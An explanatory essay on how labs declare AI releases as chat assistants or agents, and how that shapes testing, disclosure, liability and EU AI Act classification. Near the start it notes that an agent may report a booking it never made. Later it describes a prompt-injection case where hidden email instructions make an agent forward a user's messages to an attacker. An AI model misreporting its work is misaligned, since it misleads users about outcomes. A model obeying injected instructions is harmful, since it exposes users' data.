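# How a lab's declared intended use, as an agent or as a chat assistant, shapes evaluation and liability

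## What a declared use is, and the rules that refer to it

When a lab releases an AI model, it usually publishes a statement of what the model is for. Some labs present a release as a chat assistant, a product that produces text or media for a person to read and decide whether to act on. Others present it as an agent, a system that uses software tools to take a series of actions toward a goal, with limited human supervision. A release's declared use mode is the lab's statement that it is mainly for conversation or mainly for acting through tools. Engineers choose tests based on that statement, and regulators and courts may later hold the lab to it. One model can run both kinds of product, so the model itself doesn't determine which mode the lab declares.

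### One model, two products

On its own, a language model takes in text, and often images, and produces more text. A company turns it into an agent by adding a harness, a program that gives the model tools, carries out its actions and manages the information it receives. A tool is any operation the harness will perform on request, such as opening a web page, editing a file or submitting a form. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, distinguishes model from harness in the glossary for Claude Code, its product for writing software: "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it." Anthropic adds that without tools, Claude can only respond with text.

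The harness works in a loop. It sends the model the user's request, along with standing instructions and a description of the available tools. The model's output names a tool and its inputs. The harness checks the user's permission settings, runs the tool and returns the result to the model, whose next output may name another tool. A one-sentence request can lead to dozens of such actions. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives the example of a request to fix a program's failing tests. The agent runs the tests, reads the errors, searches for the relevant files, reads and edits them, and runs the tests again.

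Suppose a customer wants to cancel a subscription. A chat assistant tells her to open the account page, choose "cancel" and allow for the notice period. It may also draft an email for her. The subscription continues until she acts, and if the directions are out of date, she will probably notice when she cannot find the button. An agent with access to her browser opens the site under her login, clicks past the offers to stay and confirms the cancellation. If it cancels the wrong account or accepts a discounted twelve-month plan, the mistake takes effect before she reads anything.

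Advice can also do damage. If the assistant gives her the wrong deadline and she believes it, she may pay for another year. But with advice, a person has a chance to catch the error before acting on it.

An agent can also report an action that it has not performed. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing, distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome. An agent may finish by saying that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. For the subscription, the streaming company's billing record shows the outcome. The customer also cannot always undo the action. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so that a user can restore the old version, but this does not cover databases or other remote systems, such as the one that holds the billing record.

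How closely a human supervises an agent depends partly on its settings. In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent asks the user before editing files or running commands. In plan mode, it researches and proposes changes without editing the source files, much as an adviser would. In auto mode, a second model reviews most actions in the user's place. Recent versions start interactive terminal sessions in auto mode. The user can switch modes with a keyboard shortcut.

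The vocabulary is correspondingly loose. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), an industry body's brief, says that "AI agent" has no settled definition. Its list of agent types begins with conversational assistants that can execute code and connect to outside services. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a study of EU law by Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, emphasizes independent action towards complex goals under limited oversight. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) describes continuing confusion between *harness* and *scaffold*, which Anthropic treats as synonyms. A declared use mode therefore has to state what a release is *mainly* for. A chat assistant that can search the web and run code already does some of what an agent does, and a reader who wants to know how much must check its tools and permissions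 as well as its label.

### The chain from developer to user

There are usually several parties between the lab and the person who types the request. The developer, which EU law calls the provider of the model, is the lab that trains and releases it. An integrator builds a product on another company's model. A deployer is the person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. The user is whoever gives the system a task.

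In the subscription example, a lab trains the model. A software firm adds a harness with a web browser and sells the result as an agent for household bills. A bank offers the agent to its customers, and one of them asks it to cancel the streaming service. The agent does this through the streaming company's website, although the company has not agreed to any of these arrangements. The Frontier Model Forum says that such merchants and host sites have a role in keeping agents secure, as do the firms that supply tools and harnesses.

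One company can fill several of these roles. Anthropic develops Claude and also makes the harness in Claude Code. A business that runs an agent on its own accounts is both the deployer and the user.

The lab at the top of this chain declares the intended use, but companies further down often add the tools. Gardhouse and colleagues observe that model developers generally have more technical expertise, while downstream companies know the setting in which the system will run. They add that a developer cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only when the model is built into a particular agent with particular tools. For example, a lab can truthfully declare that a model is intended for conversation, and an integrator can then give that model a browser and a customer's password.

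### From model cards to system cards

The practice of stating a model's intended use in a standard document goes back to *Model Cards for Model Reporting* by Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), who proposed that each released model come with a model card, a record of one to two pages. They complained that machine learning had no standard way to report what a model could do, although companies were already using models in medicine, hiring and policing. Researchers had found serious errors only after products were in use, such as commercial face recognition that failed on darker-skinned women.

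A card has nine parts. They run from basic details of the model, through the data and measures behind its test results, to ethical considerations and caveats. The second part, "Intended Use", contains three fields:

- **Primary intended uses:** the tasks the developer had in mind, as broad or as narrow as the developer chooses.
- **Primary intended users:** for example hobbyists or businesses.
- **Out-of-scope uses:** related tasks to which people might wrongly apply the model. Mitchell and colleagues took the idea from warning labels on food and toys, and one of their examples is "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens" (a token is a word or part of a word).

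Mitchell and colleagues linked declared use to testing from the beginning. They wanted the intended use to frame the statistics in the rest of the card, and held that a developer must examine it to decide which groups of people to report results for separately. Their two worked examples were a detector of smiles in photographs and a detector of toxic comments. For models that do one thing, stating the task comes close to fully describing the use. The use of a general-purpose language model is harder to describe, since "answering questions and completing tasks" covers nearly everything.

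*Building Trust* (2024) pointed out that the intended-use fields cover who will use a model and for what, but not how, which is the most important gap for agents. Cancelling subscriptions would be entered as the same use whether the model explains the procedure or carries it out. *Building Trust* also proposed a separate statement of scope, listing known problems that the producer does not mean to fix. One sample entry reads, "This is an LLM with no protections; prompt injections are out of scope." (An LLM is a large language model, and prompt injections are instructions hidden in material an agent reads, meant to divert it from its user's task.) Such an entry is candid, but it leaves whoever builds on the model to deal with the problem. The template in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) still has all three original fields and extends the out-of-scope field to potential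 misuse.

System cards respond to a different objection, that a model is only one component of a product. In February 2022 Meta published a prototype card for the system that ranks posts in Instagram's feed. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) gives the example of a company that might use one image classifier both to flag harmful content and to recommend posts. A card for the classifier alone would not explain either system. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) credits Meta with the argument that risk lies at the boundary of the whole system. OpenAI acknowledged both model cards and system cards as predecessors in a footnote to its *DALL·E 3 System Card* of October 2023, on its image generator. That card covers safeguards outside the image model, such as refusals by ChatGPT and filters on users' requests. The system card has since become the document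 in which a lab describes a release's uses, tests, risks and safeguards, and it is usually much longer than Mitchell and colleagues had in mind.

Labs and developers document intended use unevenly. *AI System Disclosures*, a review of early disclosures by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, found that Google had published a card with intended uses for PaLM 2, the model behind its Bard chatbot, but no such document for Bard itself. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) reports that 67% of the roughly two million models on the sharing platform Hugging Face have a model card, and that the median card is about 238 words long. That leaves little room to describe an intended use, let alone the tools that go with it.

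### The minimum of law

A declared use matters under both liability law, which determines who pays after harm, and regulation, which sets duties that apply beforehand. The table gives the basic types and why intended use matters to each.

| Type of rule | How it works | Why intended use matters |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Courts enforce the promises that parties made to each other. | A lab's description of a product can form part of what it promised, and its terms can forbid other uses. |
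| Negligence | Someone who fails to take reasonable care pays for the foreseeable harm that results. | A lab can hardly call harm unforeseeable when it arose in a use that the lab recommended. |
| Strict product liability | The maker of a defective product pays for the harm it causes, however careful the maker was. | Courts judge whether a product is defective partly by the use for which the maker presented it. |
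| Design defect | The fault lies in the design, so every copy of the product has it. | A design can be safe enough for giving advice and too dangerous for taking actions. |
| Failure to warn | The maker left out instructions or warnings that could have prevented the harm. | The risks a maker has to mention depend on what it invites people to do with the product. |
| Regulation before harm | A public authority enforces duties such as testing and disclosure, even if nobody has suffered harm. | Under the EU AI Act, the intended use helps to decide which duties apply. |

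A product can be defective because of its design or because its maker failed to warn of a risk. Depending on the country, claims over these defects fall under negligence, strict liability or both. In Canada, they fall under negligence. According to the law firm Torys' *Who is responsible when AI causes harm?*, a designer there is liable if it did not take reasonable steps to make the product safe for its intended use, and the claimant must show that this failure caused the harm. A third type, the manufacturing defect, occurs when a single copy departs from a sound design. This category fits software poorly, though Herbosch (2025) argues in *Liability for AI Agents* that courts should treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect.

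A product that only talks can still create liability for the company that deploys it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a customer booked a flight relying on incorrect information about company policy from the airline's website chatbot. A tribunal in British Columbia made the airline honour what the chatbot had said. It held that a company must take reasonable care to ensure that the information on its website is accurate, whether it comes from a fixed page or a chatbot.

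The most detailed regulatory law is the EU AI Act, in force since August 2024. Most of its duties for AI systems apply to those it classes as high-risk. An agent is high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, or if its intended use lies in one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. Being an agent is not enough on its own. Under the Act, the provider's own instructions, promotion, statements and technical documents determine the "intended purpose", so the developer's words have legal effect even before anyone sues. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the EU has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

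California's law on frontier models, SB 53, requires developers to publish a transparency report no later than a model's release (*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). Governor Newsom signed the law on 29 September 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025), and it took effect in January 2026. The report must contain seven basic items, including the model's intended uses, any general restrictions on use, and the languages and types of output it supports. A model card can serve as the report, according to Clifford Chance's *SB 53 California sets standards for AI transparency* (2025), and violations carry civil penalties of up to $1 million each. The seven items don't include the model's tools, so a developer using the list to disclose that a release is meant to act as an agent would most naturally do so under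 intended uses.

### Three decisions that depend on the declaration

A lab must first decide what to test. If it declares a release for conversation, it can ask the model questions and grade the answers, checking whether the directions for cancelling are correct and whether the assistant mentions the notice period. If it declares an agent, the test always evaluates the harness and the model together, as Anthropic's guide points out. The lab must therefore choose a harness, let the agent act in a realistic copy of the website and check the account afterwards. The result holds for that combination of harness and model, so an integrator with a different harness can't assume it applies to their product.

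The lab must also decide what misuse to expect. Prompt injection is older than agents, but the Frontier Model Forum explains why agents make it more dangerous. A stranger can send an email containing hidden instructions that cause the user's email agent to collect sensitive messages from the inbox and forward them to the attacker. The same text pasted into a chat assistant without tools could spoil a summary, but the assistant couldn't send anything. The harm also depends on what the agent can access, and an agent limited to a few harmless tools can do little damage even when the injection succeeds. A lab that declares a release for agents has reason to plan for this attack from the start, while a lab that declares it for chat must ask how likely integrators are to add tools later.

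Herbosch argues, on economic grounds, that a deployer's responsibility for harm should grow with the information it has received from the developer. On that view, a precise declaration that a model is for conversation only would shift some of that responsibility to the bank or software firm that turned it into an agent, while a vague one would leave more of it with the lab. He limits this argument because a developer that cannot fully predict how its system will behave cannot fully inform anyone about it. For highly complex applications such as autonomous vehicles, he thinks strict liability is probably the most suitable regime. His argument also applies only to people who chose to use the system. A patient whose doctor relies on an AI agent, or a cyclist struck by a partly self-driving car, had no chance to weigh the developer's statement, and Herbosch would give either one a claim against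 both the developer and the deployer.

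## Writing the declaration and checking that it is consistent

Herbosch's argument rewards a developer for a precise declaration, but labs rarely put theirs in one document. A reviewer has to piece it together from at least eight places:

- the system card
- the launch post, where the lab picks its example tasks
- the product name, which can state a mode outright ("ChatGPT agent") or give no hint of one ("Muse")
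- advertising, including the short description that a web page supplies to search engines
- the terms of service, which are the lab's contract with the user
- the usage policy, which lists forbidden uses, often for all of a company's products at once
- developer documentation, which tells integrators what tools the model supports
- the default tools and permissions, which determine what the product can do before anyone changes a setting

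Marketing staff, lawyers and engineers often write a product's statements of intended use separately, and the wording becomes inconsistent. Dots, the personal agents that OpenAI launched on 29 September 2026, are an example. The first line of OpenAI's *Introducing dots* calls them "always-on agents built to handle everything", but the page's description for search engines uses the phrase "a proactive assistant". In the Japanese edition, *dots のご紹介* (2026), that description uses the word for "autonomous" instead of "proactive". A proactive assistant might only make suggestions, whereas an autonomous one presumably acts on them.

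Default settings matter as much as the declaration's wording, because they determine what the product does for users who never change them. According to the documentation quoted in the AI Agent Index's *Codex* entry, OpenAI's coding agent Codex can at first only inspect files and answer questions, and the user must approve every edit or command. At this stage it is close to an adviser. Once the user marks a folder as trusted, Codex can change files there without asking, which makes it plainly an agent.

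A default can also determine whether an administrator must act to let an agent into a workplace or to keep it out. OpenAI launched its GPT-6 Astra model switched off for Enterprise customers, so an administrator had to enable it. Dots were also off at first, but *Getting started with your dot* explains that from 18 November 2026 they became available in eligible workspaces unless the administrator opted out. By the end of that month, any member of staff in those workspaces could create a dot if the administrator had done nothing.

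Safety results also depend on default settings. On OpenAI's internal computer-use safety benchmark, where lower is better, the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 22.0% without automatic review of its actions and 4.3% with it. A declaration that omits the review therefore doesn't describe the product that scored 4.3%.

### Training, sale and prohibition

Readers easily confuse what a lab trained a model to do, what it sells the model for and what it forbids. The three differ in OpenAI's September 2026 launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI says it trained the model for professional work, and sells it for tasks such as filling in forms, updating customer records and reviewing code for security flaws. In tests without the usual safeguards, Astra could write working attacks on software, but the released version refuses to produce even a proof-of-concept exploit, a small program demonstrating that a flaw is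 usable. OpenAI also announced that it would loosen this restriction within weeks for more kinds of defensive work. The restriction therefore applied to one version at one date, and a reviewer could not have inferred it from the model's abilities.

Prohibitions also differ in strength. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes at least three ways of enforcing them for its July 2025 agent. The usage policy binds the user by contract, training makes the model refuse certain tasks, and the system blocks some websites. Only the website block stops the agent regardless of what the model outputs. The card rules out transfers between financial accounts, but this rule relied largely on training. The model refused 89% of such high-stakes financial tasks in OpenAI's test, so the rule does not mean that the agent cannot make transfers. It would help if labs stated whether each exclusion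 rests on contract, training or a technical block.

The same goes for approvals. OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to ask before it completes a purchase or sends an email, but a statement about training is weaker than a guarantee that the harness will hold every purchase until the user agrees.

### The parts of an agent declaration

Besides the three intended-use fields of a model card, an agent's declaration needs to state what the agent can access, what it is allowed to do there, who monitors it and which configuration the lab tested. The table shows what the software firm in the subscription example might write for its household-bills agent.

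| Part | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Tasks | Find, cancel and renegotiate a customer's subscriptions and utility contracts. |
| Tools and accounts | A web browser, the supplier accounts that the customer connects, and her inbox (read-only). No access to bank accounts. |
| Permitted actions | Fill in forms and write to suppliers. Cancel a contract or accept a new price only after approval. |
| Supervision | The customer approves each binding step on a screen showing the supplier, price and end date. If she does not answer, the agent waits. |
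| Users | Adult customers of the bank, for contracts in their own names. |
| Exclusions | Insurance, loans and other people's accounts. The terms forbid these uses, and the harness blocks the main insurers' and lenders' sites. |
| Test conditions | Results hold for model version 3 in harness version 12, with approvals on and the inbox read-only. |

Supervision is the hardest of these to describe, since "human in the loop" can mean almost anything. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses a five-level scale based on the user's role. The user is an operator who directs the work at level 1, a collaborator at level 2, a consultant at level 3, an approver at level 4, and only an observer at level 5. The household-bills agent would mostly be at level 4. Most products cover a range of levels, so a declaration should give the default level and the highest level a user can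 select.

Test conditions matter because labs often measure something slightly different from what they sell. OpenAI notes in the ChatGPT agent card that its prompt-injection figures cover only the model's behaviour, not the other protections around it. With Astra, OpenAI compared several companies' models in a generic harness, without the extra protections that its own customers normally get. OpenAI also warns that its evaluation results may differ slightly from how ChatGPT performs in use, because the standing instructions and tools differ. These are reasonable ways to run a test, provided the declaration states them next to the score.

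### Four declarations compared

ChatGPT agent, Astra, Dots and Muse were all released to take actions, but their makers declare them quite differently. Muse is Meta's personal agent, launched on 8 September 2026. Astra is a model rather than a finished product, and customers can also reach it through an API, which lets other companies' software use the model.

| | ChatGPT agent (July 2025) | GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Dots (September 2026) | Muse (September 2026) |
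|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it is | A product with its own model | A general model for several products and the API | A product that runs on Astra | A product that runs on Meta's Muse Spark |
| Example tasks | Brief the user on meetings, buy ingredients for a meal | Fill in forms, update customer records, test software | Update a presentation, start a refund request | Book travel, sell a car, lower a bill |
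| Tools and accounts | Remote browser, restricted terminal, connected apps | Depends on the product or integrator | Own cloud computer, over 4,000 connectable apps | Own cloud computer and browser, apps the user connects |
| Approval | Before purchases, emails and similar actions | Varies by product | User chooses what the dot can do alone | Before "sensitive actions" such as emails and purchases |
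| Some stated limits | No gambling, regulated goods or account transfers | No proof-of-concept exploits at launch | Limits that the user defines | Access levels that the user sets |

ChatGPT agent has the most exact declaration of the four. It combined two earlier OpenAI products, one that wrote research reports and one that operated a browser, and added a terminal for running code. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) announced the change of mode with the words "ChatGPT now thinks and acts". The system card limits this broad claim with specific defaults. The terminal could fetch only images and certain datasets from the internet. When the user was logged in to an email or bank account, Watch Mode paused the agent if she stopped watching. OpenAI also turned off ChatGPT's memory for the agent so that a prompt injection could not extract its contents.

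OpenAI reserved the right to revisit each of these defaults, and it has since marked the launch post as outdated. A dot, by contrast, starts with context from ChatGPT memory. Newer protections may justify this. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a separate check before a dot acts. Even so, anyone who applied the 2025 card's assumptions to the 2026 product would be wrong about what an attacker could reach. Each product therefore needs its own dated declaration.

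Newer products also leave more of the supervision to the user. ChatGPT Work, an agent that OpenAI launched in July 2026, lets the user decide what it can access, when it checks in and when it needs approval, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job*. This gives a careful user more control, but it makes the declaration harder to write, because a tester cannot know from "the user decides" which setting to test. It is safest to test both the default and the loosest setting.

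Astra's declaration is the least specific about the setting, as one would expect of a general model. Its launch post leads with computer use and delegated work, and a second post directs customers to ChatGPT Work, Codex or the API. Supervision depends on how the customer reaches the model. If a safety check interrupts a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but in the API the task stops. According to a footnote in the launch post, the version of GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT's ordinary chat differed slightly from the version in Codex, ChatGPT Work and the API. One model name can therefore cover both a chat version and an agent version, so a reviewer should ask which one the lab tested.

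The list of tasks is the weak point for Dots. "Everything" sets no boundary, and the examples have broadened as the audience has grown. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* reported workplace jobs such as scheduling meetings and debugging computer systems. When OpenAI extended Dots to its $20-a-month Plus plan and to Europe in December, its *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* added household jobs, such as looking for apartments and claiming back the difference when a television drops in price. In the television example, the dot starts the refund request "once you approve". That wording is more useful to a reviewer than "everything" because it specifies an action and the person who authorises it.

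### What agent developers publish

The best evidence on how other developers document their agents comes from the AI Agent Index. The first edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), found plenty of public information about what agents could do but little about their safety. The second edition covers 30 agents as they stood on 31 December 2025, so it includes ChatGPT agent but predates Astra, Dots and Muse.

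Staufer and colleagues selected 30 agents from 95 candidates. To qualify, a system had to work with little supervision, break a broad goal into steps, change things in its environment and adapt to new tasks. In practice, it had to make at least three tool calls in a row without help and have permission to write to a computer as well as read from it. The system also had to be publicly available and either come from a significant developer or attract wide interest. The team included general-purpose systems "regardless of how they are advertised", so a developer could not keep its product out by calling it an assistant. Twelve of the 30 agents are chat applications with tools, 5 work mainly through a browser or device, and 13 automate business processes.

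For each agent, the team filled in 45 fields using public documents, and then gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries. The main results on safety are:

- Four agents have a system card of their own: ChatGPT agent, Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. (The paper's case study of ChatGPT agent counts only two, leaving out Codex and Claude Code.)
- For 25 of the 30, the team found no published results from the developer's own safety tests, and for 23 it found no information about outside testing.
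- Of the 240 safety fields, 135 are empty. The share is 44% for chat applications, 60% for browser agents and 66% for business platforms.

The counts measure disclosure, so "none found" in the Index means the team saw no public information. A developer may have run tests without publishing them. Only four companies replied with substantive comments, so some errors may remain. The team also recorded only documents about the agent itself, so an agent built on a thoroughly tested model can still have empty fields. That seems the right choice here, because the tests of the model may never have involved the agent's tools.

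Declaring a use mode is also difficult when the same chat window handles ordinary questions and tasks that end in a purchase, as in the case study of ChatGPT agent. Staufer and colleagues warn that users may not anticipate which requests will have real consequences. Muse has the same problem, since *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (Axios, 2026) compares Muse's interface to a text thread. A declaration for such a product should state when the product moves from answering to acting and how the user will know.

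### A consistency check, applied to Muse

A reviewer can check a declaration in five steps:

1. Save dated copies of the material from all eight places, in each language in which the lab sells the product.
2. Fill in the seven parts of the declaration from each document separately, and leave a blank where it gives no answer.
3. Open a new account and record the tools, permissions and approvals before changing anything.
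4. Mark every part where the documents disagree with each other or with the account.
5. Compare the result with the published tests, and note any tool or setting that the tests left out.

If two of the lab's statements about intended use conflict, the reviewer should assume the broader use until the lab corrects one of them. The EU AI Act's definition of intended purpose covers promotional materials as well as instructions for use, so a lab that advertises a broader use can't rule it out by describing a narrower one in the manual.

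Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) is clear about use mode. It says the product "doesn't just answer questions, it actually does the work", and the tools it describes are consistent with that. Muse can open a browser, fill out forms and negotiate for the user, and it keeps working after she closes the app. But the launch page leaves out some tools. TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop* also lists a file system and a terminal, which a tester would want to know about because an attacker could try to use them.

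Meta writes that it built Muse for "billions of people worldwide" and that anyone can use it out of the box. But SecurityWeek's *Meta Launches Personal AI Agent, Muse, Emphasizes Safety and Privacy* reports that at launch Muse was available only to people aged 18 and over in the US. Meta could fix this inconsistency by adding a sentence about these limits to the launch page.

Supervision is a more serious problem. According to the launch page, Muse checks with the user before sensitive actions such as sending an email, and the user can choose whether Muse may only read her mail or also send messages on her behalf. It is unclear whether allowing Muse to send messages removes the need to approve each one. A separate program, Sentinel, must approve everything that Muse sends to the internet, and it asks the user "when needed". According to SiliconANGLE, Sentinel looks for an existing policy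 that authorises the action. If a standing policy is enough, Muse could negotiate a phone bill from start to finish before the user saw any of the messages.

Meta also doesn't make clear which other actions count as sensitive. Muse can connect to financial, health and smart-home accounts, but Meta's examples of actions needing approval are emails and purchases. A user might reasonably expect Muse to ask before unlocking a front door or moving money between accounts, but the launch page doesn't specify whether it will. The page also doesn't list any forbidden tasks, whereas OpenAI listed gambling and account transfers for ChatGPT agent.

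The launch page has no test results, so the reviewer would next check the posts on safety and design that Meta links there. The reviewer would need to revisit any results in them when Meta brings Muse to its AI glasses, or when it introduces a planned version that encrypts the user's data so that Meta cannot read it. In the meantime, a tester should run the email tasks twice, once with read-only access and once with permission to send, and record each time whether Muse asks before sending a message.

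## How far EU regulators accept the declaration

Gaps like those in Meta's launch page could change a product's legal status in the EU, where Muse was not available at launch. The AI Act classifies AI systems mainly by the purpose their providers state, and under draft European Commission guidelines, vague or contradictory statements would count against the provider. The Act also places duties on providers of the most capable models, but these depend on what a model can do, so a lab cannot avoid them by calling its model a chat assistant.

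### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse

The European Commission's *Article 3* gives the official definitions of "intended purpose" and "provider". Under Article 3(12), a system's intended purpose is the use that its provider specifies in its instructions, promotional material, statements and technical documents, including the setting and conditions for that use. The provider is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name, so it can be an integrator or a lab.

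Article 3(13) defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that departs from the intended purpose but may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. The explicit mention of AI systems matters for agents that exchange messages with one another.

Suppose a company sells an agent for office work, and a manager asks it to screen job applicants. The manager is using the agent as intended if the seller's material covers recruitment, but misusing it if the material excludes recruitment.

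The difference matters because recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, Annex III. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, gives CV-sorting software as an example. The list names specific uses within eight broad areas and is exhaustive, though the Commission can amend it. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, allow for human oversight and meet the Act's other requirements before putting it on the market.

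It must also declare the system's accuracy in the instructions. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that accuracy presupposes a correct answer, and that many agents' tasks, such as allocating scarce housing assistance, don't have one. Screening job applicants raises the same problem, since two competent recruiters can draw up different shortlists from the same CVs.

### Paragraphs 10 to 14 of the draft guidelines

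According to Gardhouse and colleagues, these definitions leave unsettled whether a provider can avoid high-risk classification just by describing its agent's use as outside Annex III, or whether authorities will look past the description to how people actually use the agent. The European Commission proposed an answer on 19 May 2026, in paragraphs 10 to 14 of its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

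Paragraph 10 repeats the definition of intended purpose and excludes foreseeable misuse from it. Under paragraph 11, providers should describe a system's functions and uses unambiguously.

Paragraph 12 applies this to general-purpose systems. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat high-risk uses as part of the intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do.

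A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples, overall presentation or product positioning promote the excluded use. The Commission wants any limits to be clear, concrete and coherent across all materials. It counts contracts, terms of service and usage policies among those materials, although Article 3(12) does not name them.

Paragraph 13 leaves the initial assessment to the provider, under the supervision of market surveillance authorities, the bodies that police products on sale. Paragraph 14 notes that resellers, customers and other third parties can take on a provider's duties under Article 25.

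The law firm DLA Piper (2026) thinks paragraph 12 may be hard to meet, because many general-purpose providers advertise uses in recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions. OpenAI describes Dots as "built to handle everything", which a regulator following the draft could read as including recruitment unless the company's other documents consistently excluded high-risk uses.

A provider could object that the draft goes further than the law allows. Article 3(12) refers to the use that the provider has specified, and a provider whose documents never mention recruitment has arguably not specified it. Foreseeability belongs to the definition of misuse. The Commission could reply that a provider that promises to handle all office work has specified recruitment, because recruitment is office work. That reply is convincing when the provider made such a sweeping claim, but weaker when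 it listed a few narrow tasks and did not think to exclude hiring.

The Commission doesn't appear to have adopted a final version of the guidelines by 5 December 2026. *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide from the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, reports that the Commission extended its consultation deadline from 23 June to 23 July and promised a final text by the end of the year. That text will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. But national authorities are expected to follow the Commission's approach, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high-risk AI systems*. A lab writing a declaration now should follow the draft and recheck paragraph 12 once the final version is out.

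### Why a chat label offers little protection

Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a lab cannot keep a system off the high-risk list just by declaring it a chat assistant whose output a person reads before deciding. Human involvement cannot change a system's purpose, so it has no direct effect on the classification. A chat assistant intended to rank job applicants for a manager is therefore on the list, as is an agent that ranks them and sends the rejections. Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, gives employers the same warning about tools that materially influence a hiring decision.

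The Commission would assess several agents as one system when together they serve a high-risk purpose, so a provider also cannot avoid high-risk classification by splitting the work between them. For example, this would apply if one agent collects CVs, another summarises them and a third scores them.

Article 6(3) exempts some systems whose purpose is on the high-risk list, such as those that perform narrow procedural or preparatory tasks or improve work that a person has already completed. ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission's new guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* gives document classification as an example of exempt work. Human supervision may help a provider show that a system's task qualifies, but adding an approval step is not enough on its own.

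An office agent that only files job applications by vacancy might therefore qualify for the exemption, but one that ranks applicants by predicted performance would not, because the exemption excludes systems that profile people. Profiling broadly means evaluating people automatically from their personal data.

### An office agent under three sets of documents

The office agent can read email attachments, fill in spreadsheets and send messages. Its maker advertises it for "all your office work" and did not design it for recruitment, but it could easily score 200 CVs and invite ten applicants to interview. The table applies paragraph 12 to three versions of the maker's documents.

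| What the documents state | Likely classification under the draft | Who has the provider's duties if a customer screens applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about recruitment | High-risk, because the agent is broadly applicable and screening is feasible and foreseeable | The maker |
| Recruitment excluded only in the terms of service | High-risk if the marketing promotes hiring tasks, and probably also if it promises "all your office work" | The maker |
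| Recruitment excluded in every document | Not high-risk on account of recruitment | Possibly the customer, under Article 25 |

When the documents don't mention hiring, the maker must still assess the agent's intended use before putting it on the market. The agent can be high-risk even if no customer ever uses it to screen job applicants.

An exclusion that appears only in the terms is the hardest case. If a demonstration video shows the agent shortlisting candidates, the exclusion clearly fails under the draft. If the marketing never mentions hiring, the maker can argue that it has not promoted that use. However, marketing the agent for "all your office work" still contradicts the terms, and the Commission asks for all materials to be consistent, so the maker would be unwise to rely on that argument.

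To exclude recruitment everywhere, the maker would have to qualify its slogan, remove any hiring templates and check the description it supplies to search engines. A ready-made connection to recruitment software would also undermine the exclusion. The same agent could grade students' exams or assess loan applications, which are also listed uses, so the maker needs to exclude those as well or replace "all your office work" with a short list of intended tasks.

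Paragraph 12 covers how the maker presents the agent but does not require the agent to refuse excluded tasks. A maker could therefore exclude recruitment in every document and still sell an agent that ranks CVs on request. This is a weakness in the draft, because a technical block would protect applicants better than consistent wording.

The Act is stricter about sexual images of children and intimate images of identifiable people made without their consent. Since 2 December 2026 it has banned certain AI systems that generate them. The rule, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers systems intended for this purpose and systems for which such images are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result without significant technical modification. Providers of the second group need reasonable and adequate safeguards that reliably prevent the images.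 A disclaimer alone would not meet that standard, whether the product is a chat assistant or an agent.

### When a customer becomes the provider

Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, the official amended text, a distributor, deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it:

- puts its own name or trademark on a system that is already high-risk
- substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk afterwards
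- changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose system, so that it becomes high-risk

Customers of the office agent are most likely to become providers of a high-risk system by changing the agent's purpose. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* gives the example of Microsoft's Copilot assistant. If Microsoft's usage policy forbids screening job applications and someone at a customer company uses Copilot for that anyway, the company may become the provider of a high-risk system. Scannell, of the law firm William Fry, calls the provisions a potential "massive time bomb" because a company might not notice that it has become a provider.

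It is doubtful whether one employee's request should be enough to change an agent's intended purpose, since the provider's materials define that purpose and uploading a CV does not alter them. A company that adopts a hiring procedure built around the agent has a weaker defence. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the think tank CERRE, adds that the purpose and risk class of agentic systems can be hard to discern, so a customer may not know what the original purpose and class were. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

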